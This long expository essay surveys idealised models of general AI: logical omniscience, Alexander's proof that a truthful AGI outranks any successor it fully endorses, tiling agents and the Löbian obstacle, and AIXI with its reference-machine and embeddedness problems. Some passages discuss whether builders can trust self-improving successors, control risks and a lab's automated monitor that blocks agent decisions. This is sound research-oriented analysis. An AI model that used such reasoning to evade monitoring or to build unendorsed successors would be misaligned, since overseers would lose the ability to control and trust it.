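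Hintikka gave two replies, and Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both fail. The first was that the model describes an idealised kind of knowledge. If a person would accept an argument showing that something follows from what she knows, she cannot reasonably keep saying that she does not know it. Jago objects that some arguments are too long for anyone to follow, so nobody would ever accept them. Hintikka could require only that a proof exists, whether or not anyone could follow it. But then his reply is only that the conclusion follows from the premises, which gives no reason to think that the model is about knowledge.

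Hintikka's second reply, from 1975, gave up the assumption of omniscience. He argued that people may regard a situation as possible when it contains a contradiction too subtle for them to notice. For instance, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a mathematician could reasonably have wondered whether there was a counterexample, although logically there could not be one.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker tried to keep the standard model and explain away apparent ignorance. On his view, someone who seems not to know a theorem actually doesn't know a fact about language, that a certain sentence expresses a truth. He added that minds are often fragmented, so a person may hold two pieces of information without combining them. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* argues that this strategy fails even if minds are fragmented.

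Alexander is in a better position than Hintikka or Stalnaker because his definition does not require omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who uses models like Hintikka's has to accept E2. Alexander's AGI knows a sentence because it would list that sentence, and a list need not contain the consequences of its members. Closure is a separate assumption that a theorist can drop while keeping the definition.

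The difference between what an AGI has listed so far and what it would eventually list resembles the distinction philosophers often draw between explicit knowledge and implicit knowledge, which includes whatever a person could work out. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) object in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* that working things out can also destroy knowledge. In their example, Beth knows Theorem 1 because a reliable tutor told her it was true. A usually reliable professor has also told her, wrongly, that Theorem 2 is true. After painstaking work, she discovers that the theorems contradict each other, so she reasonably stops believing Theorem 1 and no longer knows it.

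This could not happen in the same way to an AGI that satisfies E3. Beth would presumably have listed Theorem 2 among the things she knew, and a truthful AGI lists no false theorems. So closure is safe for Alexander's AGI partly because he also assumes truthfulness. A machine that sometimes trusted a mistaken source could lose knowledge by reasoning, as Beth did.

Koellner accepts logical omniscience for the sake of argument because he is answering the philosopher J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorems that the human mind is not a machine. He shows that even axioms giving the mind extremely strong powers do not rule out its being a machine. Weaker axioms cannot rule it out either, so assuming strong ones makes his conclusion stronger. Extra axioms weaken Reinhardt's theorem, however, because each one reduces the number of machines it covers. The impossibility results,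 which Alexander's rule transfers to idealised AGIs in full, may therefore fail when the axioms are weakened.

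## A result from the idealised model: one AGI building another

People who expect an *intelligence explosion* think that a sufficiently advanced AI could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on. Alexander uses idealised AGIs to argue that this is harder than it sounds. He proves that if a truthful AGI builds another truthful AGI, and knows the new AGI's code and that it is truthful, then the builder ranks higher than the AGI it built on a scale of mathematical knowledge that uses infinite numbers called ordinals.

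### Programs that stand for ordinals

Ordinals continue the counting numbers. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and the rest, then by ω·2, and there is no last ordinal. Yet every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps. The first step down from ω has to land on an ordinary number, such as a million, which leaves at most a million more steps. That first number can be as large as anyone likes, so these finite descents can be arbitrarily long.

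Alexander came to ordinals by asking what ability an AGI has if it can write AGIs. "A program that prints programs" describes only the ability to write programs, and "a program that prints programs that print programs" adds just one level. He wanted a kind of program that outputs only programs of the same kind. His *Intuitive Ordinal Notations* are therefore the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set exactly when all its outputs do. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs stand for.

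| Program | Outputs | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| `End` | Nothing | 0 |
| `Print('End')` | `End` | 1 |
| `Print('Print('End')')` | `Print('End')` | 2 |
| A loop that prints `End`, wraps it in another `Print`, prints the result, and repeats forever | The three programs above, and so on without end | ω |
| A program that prints the loop | The loop | ω + 1 |

`End` belongs to the set because it has no outputs, so none can lie outside the set. Choosing the smallest such set excludes a program that prints its own code, which would otherwise have to stand for an ordinal greater than itself.

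The *ordinal intelligence* of a truthful AGI is the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every program the AGI knows to be a notation. (Again, "knows" means that it would eventually list the fact.) An AGI that knows the loop is a notation can easily conclude that a program that prints the loop is also one, as is a program that prints that program, and so on. Its ordinal intelligence is therefore at least ω·2. Getting much further takes new ideas. In his 2019 paper, Alexander writes a program for ω² by putting one loop inside another, then leaves ε₀, the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α, as an exercise for the reader.

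### Why the parent ranks higher

Call the parent X and the child Y. Each line of the proof relies on a different part of the idealisation.

1. Suppose that someone isolates Y and commands it to list every program it knows to be a notation. Some program P outputs exactly the same list. *Assumption: Y is computable, obeys the command and never stops.*
2. X can write P, and knows what P outputs. It writes a general program that simulates any AGI under this command, then pastes in Y's code. *Assumption: X knows Y's code.*
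3. X knows that everything on the list really is a notation. *Assumptions: X knows that Y is truthful, and X's knowledge is deductively closed.*
4. X knows that P is itself a notation, because all P's outputs are notations. *Assumptions: X knows this one rule about notations, and closure again.*
5. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs on Y's list. By definition, that is Y's ordinal intelligence. *Assumption: X is truthful, so P really does output Y's list.*
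6. X's ordinal intelligence is greater than the ordinal of any program that X knows to be a notation, and P is such a program. X therefore ranks above Y. *This line uses only the definition of the measure.*

Alexander says that one agent *totally endorses* another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other is truthful. Total endorsement is enough for the proof, which doesn't use the fact that X built Y. An inspector who had no part in building Y but totally endorsed it would also outrank it. The proof also doesn't need X to know that X itself is truthful, and it uses no self-referential sentence like Gödel's.

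The theorem also implies that if a machine ranks at least as high as its builder, the builder cannot know both the machine's code and that the machine is truthful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the problem of building a successor that is more intelligent than its builder and still trustworthy. If "more intelligent" means a higher ordinal, a builder that knows the successor's code has to trust it without knowing that it is truthful.

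### Lone creators and the Knight-Darwin Law

Suppose that X₁ builds X₂, which builds X₃, and so on, each knowing the next one's code and truthfulness. Their ordinal intelligence falls at every step, so there is no endless line of idealised agents in which each totally endorses the next. Alexander points out that this conclusion does not mention intelligence, so even someone who thinks that ordinals have nothing to do with intelligence has to accept it.

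He compares this to a principle from biology, the Knight-Darwin Law, named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin. It holds that there is no infinite sequence of organisms in which each is the sole parent of the next. Darwin and his contemporaries had noticed that even seemingly asexual plants occasionally cross, for instance when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen. In Alexander's version for AGIs, an infinite line of descent must include some machines with more than one creator, provided that parents know their children to be truthful and that a lone creator always knows its child's code. The two principles are similar only in structure, and neither is evidence for the other, because Darwin's came from observing living things and Alexander's follows from a property of ordinals.

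The ban on infinite lines of descent would not by itself prevent a practical intelligence explosion, which would need only finitely many generations. A founder that ranks at ω·2 could have a trillion generations of descendants before the line ended. The drop in rank from parent to child matters more, because it applies to the first child. Even then, one parent could keep building better children forever, as long as they all ranked below the parent.

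Two parents can avoid the drop. X writes part of the child's code, a second AGI, X′, writes the rest, and each keeps its part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child, but neither knows its full code, so neither can write P. The child may then outrank both of them. If X′ later showed X the missing code, X would again rank above the child because X had learned something, although the child had lost nothing.

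This exception is limited if both parents descend from one ancestor. Suppose that X₀ built X and X′ on its own, and can work out the grandchild's code and truthfulness from those of its parents. The grandchild then ranks below X₀, even if its parents hid their work from each other. Alexander leaves open how high later generations could rank if people started the population with several unrelated AGIs.

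He speculates that people who want robust AGIs should build a wide variety of them, while people who fear losing control might build only one, since the theorem would constrain its descendants. A critic could reasonably give the second idea little weight as a safety measure, because a machine does not have to name large ordinals to be dangerous.

### Copies, costs and the meaning of the scale

An AGI that knows its own code can print a copy of itself, and the copy ranks exactly as high as the original. Alexander replies that the parent cannot know the copy to be truthful, because it would then know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which Reinhardt's theorem rules out. The reply is correct, but it shows that the result depends heavily on requiring the parent to know that its child is truthful. Without that requirement, an AGI can keep its descendants at the same level forever by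 copying itself.

X doesn't need enough computing power to simulate Y, because it only pastes Y's code into a larger program and reasons about the result without running any of it. Programmers in languages such as Haskell similarly combine functions without executing them. X could paste the code without understanding it, so the size of a modern neural network is no obstacle to line 2 of the proof. Line 3 is a much greater difficulty, because X has to know that Y is truthful.

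Alexander defends the scale as a measure of intelligence by comparing it to a ladder, though he does not claim that it is the one true measure and accepts that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name. A good ladder has, for every AGI, a rung which that AGI cannot reach. His has this property because no AGI can list all the notations and nothing else. A program that did so would itself be a notation, so it would have to stand for an ordinal greater than the one it stands for, which is impossible. He also argues that climbing takes pattern recognition and creativity, since anyone can repeat the tricks that reached the last rung, but going well beyond it takes a new trick.

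The proof of his own theorem is a partial counterexample to that last claim. X outranks Y by pasting Y's code into a simulator, which takes no creativity. A high rank may therefore reflect access to another machine's code and good grounds for trusting it. The theorem still holds, but it is harder to read as a result about intelligence in the ordinary sense.

Alexander grants that the child may be faster than its parent and better at solving practical problems, perhaps so fast that the parent could never keep up with a simulation of it. He compares the successive generations of AGIs to a mathematical game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, which seems to grow with each cut but always dies if the player keeps going. Most people who worry or hope about an intelligence explosion probably care about the visible growth in speed and practical ability.

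### A child that learns after its creation

X knows Y's code when it builds Y, but Y may later learn things that X never knew. Alexander replies that because Y works in discrete steps, it will have made only finitely many observations by any given time. Someone could tell X all of those observations, and X would then outrank Y again.

But this compares Y with a parent that has received the same education. Y may outrank X as X was when it created Y. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent concludes that ε₀ is an ordinal because a mathematics professor it trusts said so. If Y meets such a professor and X never does, Y may overtake X. Y's own child could then start from a higher level, and the level could rise over generations.

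Extending Alexander's proof shows that learning can help Y catch up with X only if X doesn't know that Y would stay truthful whatever it experienced. If X did know this, it could write a program that goes through every possible finite history of inputs and lists the notations Y would know after each one. X would know that everything on the list was a notation, so it would outrank Y whatever Y had learned. X usually lacks this knowledge, because if Y believes its professor, it will list falsehoods when the professor lies.

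In Alexander's summary, an AGI cannot create a more intelligent one "without outside help". A professor is outside help, so the child that learns from one is not a counterexample. But the case limits what we can conclude from the theorem about real AI systems, which get most of their knowledge from data that people and the world supply.

### Knowing that a successor is truthful

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) had already encountered the difficulty of trusting a successor in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They modelled self-modification with agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, in a pattern that repeats like tiles. These agents take an action only if they can prove that it serves their goal. To approve a successor that also acts on proofs, an agent needs to show that whatever the successor proves is true.

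Löb's theorem applies to any formal system with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. If such a system proves "if A is provable in this system, then A is true", it also proves A. A consistent system therefore cannot prove this conditional when A is "0 = 1", the same limit that applied to Alexander's code-knowing machine. So an agent cannot vouch in general for a successor that reasons in the same system, a problem called the *Löbian obstacle*. It can vouch for one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation reasons less powerfully than the last.

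For example, suppose the first agent uses ordinary arithmetic plus ten extra assumptions, each stating that arithmetic and the earlier assumptions together prove only truths. Its successor can have nine of them, the next eight, and so on. The eleventh agent has only ordinary arithmetic and cannot approve even a copy of itself.

Alexander's theorem is similar, since in both cases a stronger reasoner can vouch for a weaker one but not the other way round. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways round this obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), they give two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The paper also suggests a more cautious arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act, or a machine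 may rewrite only certain parts of its own code.

Alexander's proof that there is no endless sequence appears to conflict with the tiling agents, which he does not discuss. He does discuss endless descending chains of theories that other logicians had built, and replies that those constructions work only in weaker languages, not for AGIs that understand concepts as strong as his. The same explanation probably covers the tiling agents. If so, an endless line may be possible when a parent only needs to trust its child about ordinary arithmetic, and impossible when it also needs to trust the child about which programs are ordinal notations. A developer who wants to know whether a successor will write safe code may not need it to be right about ordinal notations.

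The difficulty extends beyond agents that act on proofs. Self-referential sentences make standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces this inconsistency to Löb's theorem and proposes two logics that avoid it.

Another response is to give up proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes have come from statistical learning rather than logic. It adds that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation, because both depend on assumed probabilities, including the probability that the agent's memory is working. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their properties from one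 generation to the next. *Understanding Trust* sketches the first steps towards showing this for agents that maximise expected utility.

Whether Alexander's theorem survives this change depends on the kind of doubt. Suppose X gives each item on Y's list an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. X is then only about 37% confident that the first million items are all correct, and less than 0.01% confident about the first ten million. One wrong item is enough to stop P from being a notation, so X has no reason to believe that P is a notation. If X instead sees a 1% chance that one of Y's basic assumptions is false, and otherwise trusts everything Y derives, X can be 99% confident that P is a notation, and something close to the theorem still holds.

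In practice, developers test and monitor their systems. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) describes recent coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that do better on software engineering benchmarks. A good score is evidence that a new version writes working code, but it does not establish that everything the version would ever assert is true. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that in August 2026 an automated system checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents before they took effect, and blocked about 0.002% of them. Developers would not need such a system if they knew their agents were truthful and obedient.

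### Intelligence explosion in theory and in practice

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of intelligence from an explosion of speed. The best-known argument for an explosion concerns speed. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and computers do the research, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent this from happening literally. He also points out that if an agent and its surroundings speed up together, their interaction does not change. Alexander's theorem puts no limit on speed, so it does not affect the speed argument.

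Hutter has a separate reason for doubting that intelligence itself could explode. He measures intelligence on a scale from zero to one, on which AIXI has the highest possible score. Successive machines could keep getting closer to that score, but the gains would have to shrink. In a world containing only noughts and crosses, nobody could play better than perfectly, however fast they thought. He adds that a tiny advantage might still decide which agents survive, so the consequences could be large even though the scale is bounded.

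On Hutter's scale, each generation can be a little better than the last, whereas on Alexander's, a child built by a lone parent always ranks below that parent. Hutter assumes a society of agents that can build more intelligent ones, and Alexander questions that assumption. The two claims are compatible because the scales measure different things, so a child could earn more reward than its parent across a wide range of environments while knowing fewer ordinals.

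By 2026, AI companies were reporting that AI did a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude made the ratings, using about 15,000 tasks sampled from the company's records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

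AI is helping to build more capable AI, but these figures do not refute the theorem, because none of its main conditions holds. People and many AI agents work on each new model together, and the model learns from a great deal of outside data. Current models also make mathematical mistakes, so they are not truthful in Alexander's sense, and his measure is not defined for them. The companies counted completed tasks and shares of work, which can rise while ordinal intelligence falls.

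It would be equally wrong to attribute the continuing need for people to the Knight-Darwin Law. OpenAI had reported in September, in an earlier *Research acceleration* post, that people still set research priorities, judged results and decided whether to deploy a system. The agents failed at coding tasks often enough for ordinary unreliability to explain that need. A real test of the law would require an AI system that built its successor alone, without new data, and knew that the successor would never assert a mathematical falsehood. In August 2026, Anthropic rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

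## The universal AI view: an ideal agent as an upper limit

Alexander proves theorems about a class of ideal machines. Marcus Hutter, Shane Legg and their colleagues instead define one ideal agent, AIXI, and put it at the top of a scale that includes every other agent. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called AIXI a gold standard that practical general-purpose programs should aim for. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter and Legg among its fourteen authors, treats AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum that runs through human-level AGI and superintelligence. If this is right, AIXI sets an upper limit on how good any real system could become, even though nobody can build it.

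### AIXI in one line

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a number rₖ, the reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. AIXI chooses each action by the rule

aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

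The braces show what each operation ranges over, and the last sum includes only programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The rule is easiest to read from right to left:

- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of program q, which is one possible description of the environment. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), so each extra bit halves the weight.
- Σ{q} adds up the weights of all the programs that produce exactly this series of observations and rewards when the machine U runs them with the actions a₁…aₘ. U is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. A program that disagrees with what the agent has already seen drops out of the sum, which is how AIXI learns.
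- (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from the present cycle to cycle m, the end of the agent's life.
- The alternating max and Σ look ahead. AIXI assumes that it will pick the best action in each future cycle, and it averages over what the environment might do in reply. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it prepares for the opponent's best reply rather than an average one.

Suppose only two environments are possible. In both, the agent sees a 0 or a 1 and responds with a 0 or a 1. The echo game gives a reward of 1 for repeating the symbol, and the flip game gives a reward of 1 for responding with the other symbol. If their programs are 3 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. AIXI therefore considers the echo game four times as likely and begins by repeating the symbol. If it gets no reward, it rules out the echo game and flips every symbol from then on. Over 100 rounds,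 it earns a total reward of at least 99 in either game.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter extended this idea to a score for any agent in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

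Υ(π) = Σ{μ in E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for it on a chosen universal machine, called the *reference machine*. The score sums the agent's expected reward over every environment in E, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the highest score by definition, because it maximises this weighted sum.

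The two games show how much an agent's score depends on the reference machine. Suppose one agent always repeats the symbol and another always flips it. Each gets the full reward of 1 in one game and nothing in the other. On these two games alone, the repeater scores 1/8 and the flipper 1/32. On a different reference machine, where flipping is a basic operation and repeating takes extra instructions, the program lengths swap and the ranking reverses.

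| Agent | Echo game 3 bits, flip game 5 bits | Echo game 5 bits, flip game 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Always flips | 1/32 | 1/8 |

Legg and Hutter knew that program lengths depend on the machine. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* gives the standard answer that any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter program, so switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity K by at most a constant. They concluded that one can pick a machine and keep to it.

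But K is in the exponent, so adding a constant to it multiplies the weight by a constant factor. A difference of two bits changes the weight by a factor of four, which was enough to reverse the ranking here, and an interpreter of 100 bits could change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. The constant does little harm to an agent that only predicts a sequence, because a worse machine causes a limited number of extra errors, which matter less as the sequence goes on. But an agent that acts may never recover from a bad start, since its early choices determine what it sees.

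### Bad reference machines

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly AIXI can be affected by the choice of reference machine. For any computable policy, such as pressing the same button forever, there is an environment that behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. On some reference machines this environment has a very short program, so AIXI starts out almost certain that it will lose all future reward if it departs from the policy. As long as AIXI follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no such penalty, so no observation can weaken its belief.

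Suppose 1 is the highest possible value and the machine's designer sets a threshold of 0.01. With the weights in Leike and Hutter's proof, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from doing anything other than pressing the button. It therefore keeps pressing the button as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if another button would yield 1 every time. Leike and Hutter call these starting weights a *dogmatic prior*.

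An AIXI with such a prior can score arbitrarily close to the bottom of the scale when measured with an ordinary reference machine. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it can get stuck on a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores very close to the top under some reference machine.

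Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, so the result does not favour AIXI over other agents. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

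The machines in these proofs are contrived, and one could try to exclude them by requiring that the chosen machine and some ordinary one can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats Leike and Hutter's objection that this only moves the choice to the ordinary machine. Some dogmatic machines would also still meet the requirement. At a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run anything written for the ordinary one. In the other direction, the interpreter has to contain the dogmatic policy, which can be as short as "always press the same button". Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define a natural machine by how easily machines imitate one another, but the stable average he was looking for does not exist.

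Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that, on average over time, approaches the best achievable reward whichever reference machine it uses. To do so, it must deliberately take actions that it considers very likely to lose it reward or be dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent that falls into a trap it cannot escape still satisfies it, since no better reward is then achievable.

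### Bennett's criticism and the defence

In _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, Michael Timothy Bennett draws the stronger conclusion that rating software by itself is pointless. An AI's success also depends on the hardware that runs the software and on an environment that includes the people who judge the result. Changing the hardware can turn success into failure while the software stays the same. He calls the habit of rating software alone *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who thought that the pineal gland mediated between mind and body. In Bennett's account, AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine. He denies that AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure are the universal upper bounds on intelligence they are supposed to be.

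Bennett's alternative treats body, software and environment as one system. System A is more adaptable than system B if it completes every task that B completes, and others too. No change of reference machine can reverse such a ranking. But the definition leaves some pairs unranked, such as the repeater and the flipper, which each win a game that the other loses. Legg and Hutter use weights to settle such cases, and any way of settling them has to treat some tasks as more important than others.

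Majumdar (2026) reaches a similar result in *The Relativity of AGI*, with an argument that doesn't mention reference machines. Majumdar defines generality as performance on tasks from a distribution, within a fixed resource budget, and proves that every version of this definition depends on the distribution. A claim that a system is general is therefore undefined, rather than false, if no tasks are specified. Likewise, the claim that AIXI is the upper limit has no definite meaning until someone fixes the weights, after which it is true.

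Genewein and colleagues, who defend the universal view, report that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but they accept that it may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would help against a crude threat, since records of people pressing the other button unharmed would refute it. The records would not refute a threat that takes effect only after they end, although a machine on which that environment has a short program would have to be more contrived. So this training works against most bad machines that anyone would choose by accident, but it makes the ideal depend on the data.

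### Why nobody can run AIXI

Finding the complexity of an environment requires knowing whether any shorter program also produces it, which runs into the halting problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this as the reason the Legg-Hutter measure is incomputable. AIXI has the same difficulty. Hutter describes its actions as *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses at the next action that eventually stop changing, but nobody can tell when they have stopped. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) add that AIXI may be even harder to compute unless it is allowed to choose a nearly optimal action.

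In one sense, computable agents can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI. Leike and Hutter discount distant rewards, so almost all of an agent's score comes from its first k steps, for some large k. A computable agent could store a table of what AIXI would do in those steps and act arbitrarily afterwards. The scores of computable agents can therefore approach AIXI's score as a limit, and Norton's volume-to-surface examples show that this can't be taken for granted. But the proof gives no method for filling in the table, and an agent that had the table would look up its actions rather than work them out.

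Theorists have looked for more useful approximations of AIXI. AIXItl is limited to programs of length up to l that run within time t. It is computable, and Hutter proved it optimal within those limits, but it is far too slow to use. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* favours environments that a machine can compute quickly rather than those with short descriptions. It makes versions of AIXI computable, but Genewein and colleagues still class them as impractical.

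In the best-known working version, from 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the sum over all programs with a method from data compression, and the full search through possible futures with the kind of random sampling that had recently improved Go programs. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. At the time, Hutter thought this practical success finally answered the complaint that the theory was only a theory. He suggested that learning hundreds of 1980s arcade games with one algorithm would be "sensational" and looked feasible for a variant of the agent. By 2026 he had co-authored *From AGI to ASI*, which states that the theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI.

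### A universal agent without a world model

Until recently, every agent that theorists had proved optimal in such general settings worked by modelling its environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that does not. For each available action, AIQI predicts its total reward over the next H steps, and it usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It learns to make these predictions from its record of past actions and the rewards that followed. The total for any step is known only H steps later, so AIQI adds completed totals to its record at intervals of at least H steps. It occasionally acts at random so that it keeps learning about actions with low predicted rewards.

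Kim and Lee prove that, in every environment their conditions cover, AIQI's expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best achievable and stays there. They note that no deterministic agent, AIXI included, can do this in every computable environment for margins below a quarter of the maximum. AIXI is better at learning from another agent's experience. If any agent could learn to act optimally from a given record of another agent's behaviour, AIXI could too. AIQI may fail, because it learns how well each action turned out for an agent that then behaved differently.

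The caveat about BayesExp also applies to AIQI. Suppose that one of two buttons permanently ends all reward, and that AIQI acts at random 1% of the time. It then has about a 1 in 200 chance of pressing the bad button at each step, and a more than 99% chance of pressing it within 1,000 steps. The guarantee still holds afterwards, because no agent in that position could do better. AIQI and AIXI are ideal by different standards, and neither standard makes a single agent the obvious limit of intelligence.

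The proof for AIQI also requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the true one. AIQI's future rewards depend on what AIQI will do, so its hypotheses have to cover its own behaviour. AIXI does not need hypotheses about its own behaviour because it does not treat itself as part of the world.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI's formula treats actions as inputs from outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and does not suspect that the game is computing the player. A real AI system runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything around it, and events in the world can damage or rewrite the system.

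AIXI can represent something like its own death. Some programs in its sum stop producing output, and theorists often read this as a chance that the interaction ends. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One safely gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1, which is better than the 2/3 from always gambling. But AIXI has no hypothesis in which it continues with a changed way of choosing actions.

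The simplest repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as one long sequence. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter examined the idea in their paper on embeddedness, under the name *Joint AIXI*. They proved that even in almost the easiest environment possible, where the reward always equals the action (0 or 1), there are some sequences of actions for which Joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident of this rule. These sequences follow no computable pattern, and the agent's attempts to explain them interfere with its predictions of the rewards.

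Rescaling Joint AIXI's probabilities partly fixes the fault. The probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales them to add up to exactly one, it learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether this extends to environments with chance events, and think it unlikely. They also point out that their negative result assumes an adversary who picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own and might never produce a harmful sequence, so nobody has yet proved that it would fail without the adversary.

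### Why AIXI cannot model another AIXI

When two AIXI agents share a world, each is part of the other's environment. AIXI considers only computable environments, but an environment that contains an AIXI agent is generally not computable. Neither agent's hypotheses therefore include the true one, and the usual proof that it will learn to predict correctly does not apply. An agent that cannot reason properly about its equals is an odd upper limit on intelligence, especially for a world in which many similar AI systems interact.

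A finite version of this problem remains even though every real agent is computable and could be on a bigger agent's list. AIXItl considers programs that run within time t, but going through them all takes longer than t, so its list includes neither itself nor any equal rival that works in the same way.

*Reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, offer a solution. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could try to cause a contradiction by asking what it is about to output and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by giving each answer at random half the time, so the program's output is also split evenly. Theorists can use such an oracle to define a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than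 the environments it considers, so those environments can include other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter think well of this approach, partly because a program can approximate it increasingly well as it runs, but they consider its lack of any bound on computation a serious limitation.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a full theory on this idealisation. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, using hypotheses about whole *universes* that each include the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the true universe is among these hypotheses, so the agents can predict one another consistently, without an endless regress of "I predict that you predict that I predict".

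The repair changes what the ideal agent does. Suppose two identical agents separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In classical game theory, each agent should defect, because defecting gains points whatever the other does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's. If it thinks the twin will match its choice with probability p, it expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7. A preference for simpler programs raises p, because a program that describes one agent and uses the description twice is shorter than one that describes two different agents.

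Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is rational. Evidential decision theory, which Meulemans and colleagues favour for embedded agents, recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects, and choosing to cooperate does not cause the twin to cooperate. A causal decision theorist could accept all the proofs and still deny that the embedded agent is an improvement. This matters for the idea of an upper limit because two candidates for the ideal agent can now choose opposite actions in the same game.

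### From the ideal to current systems

Genewein and colleagues use the ideal to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Superintelligence might be very different from anything extrapolated from today's systems. AIXI instead gives an upper bound on average performance across environments. It does not get the highest reward in every environment, and a specialised method, such as a large neural network, may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it is fair to compare it with a training method, or with a trained model once AIXI has seen the same data.

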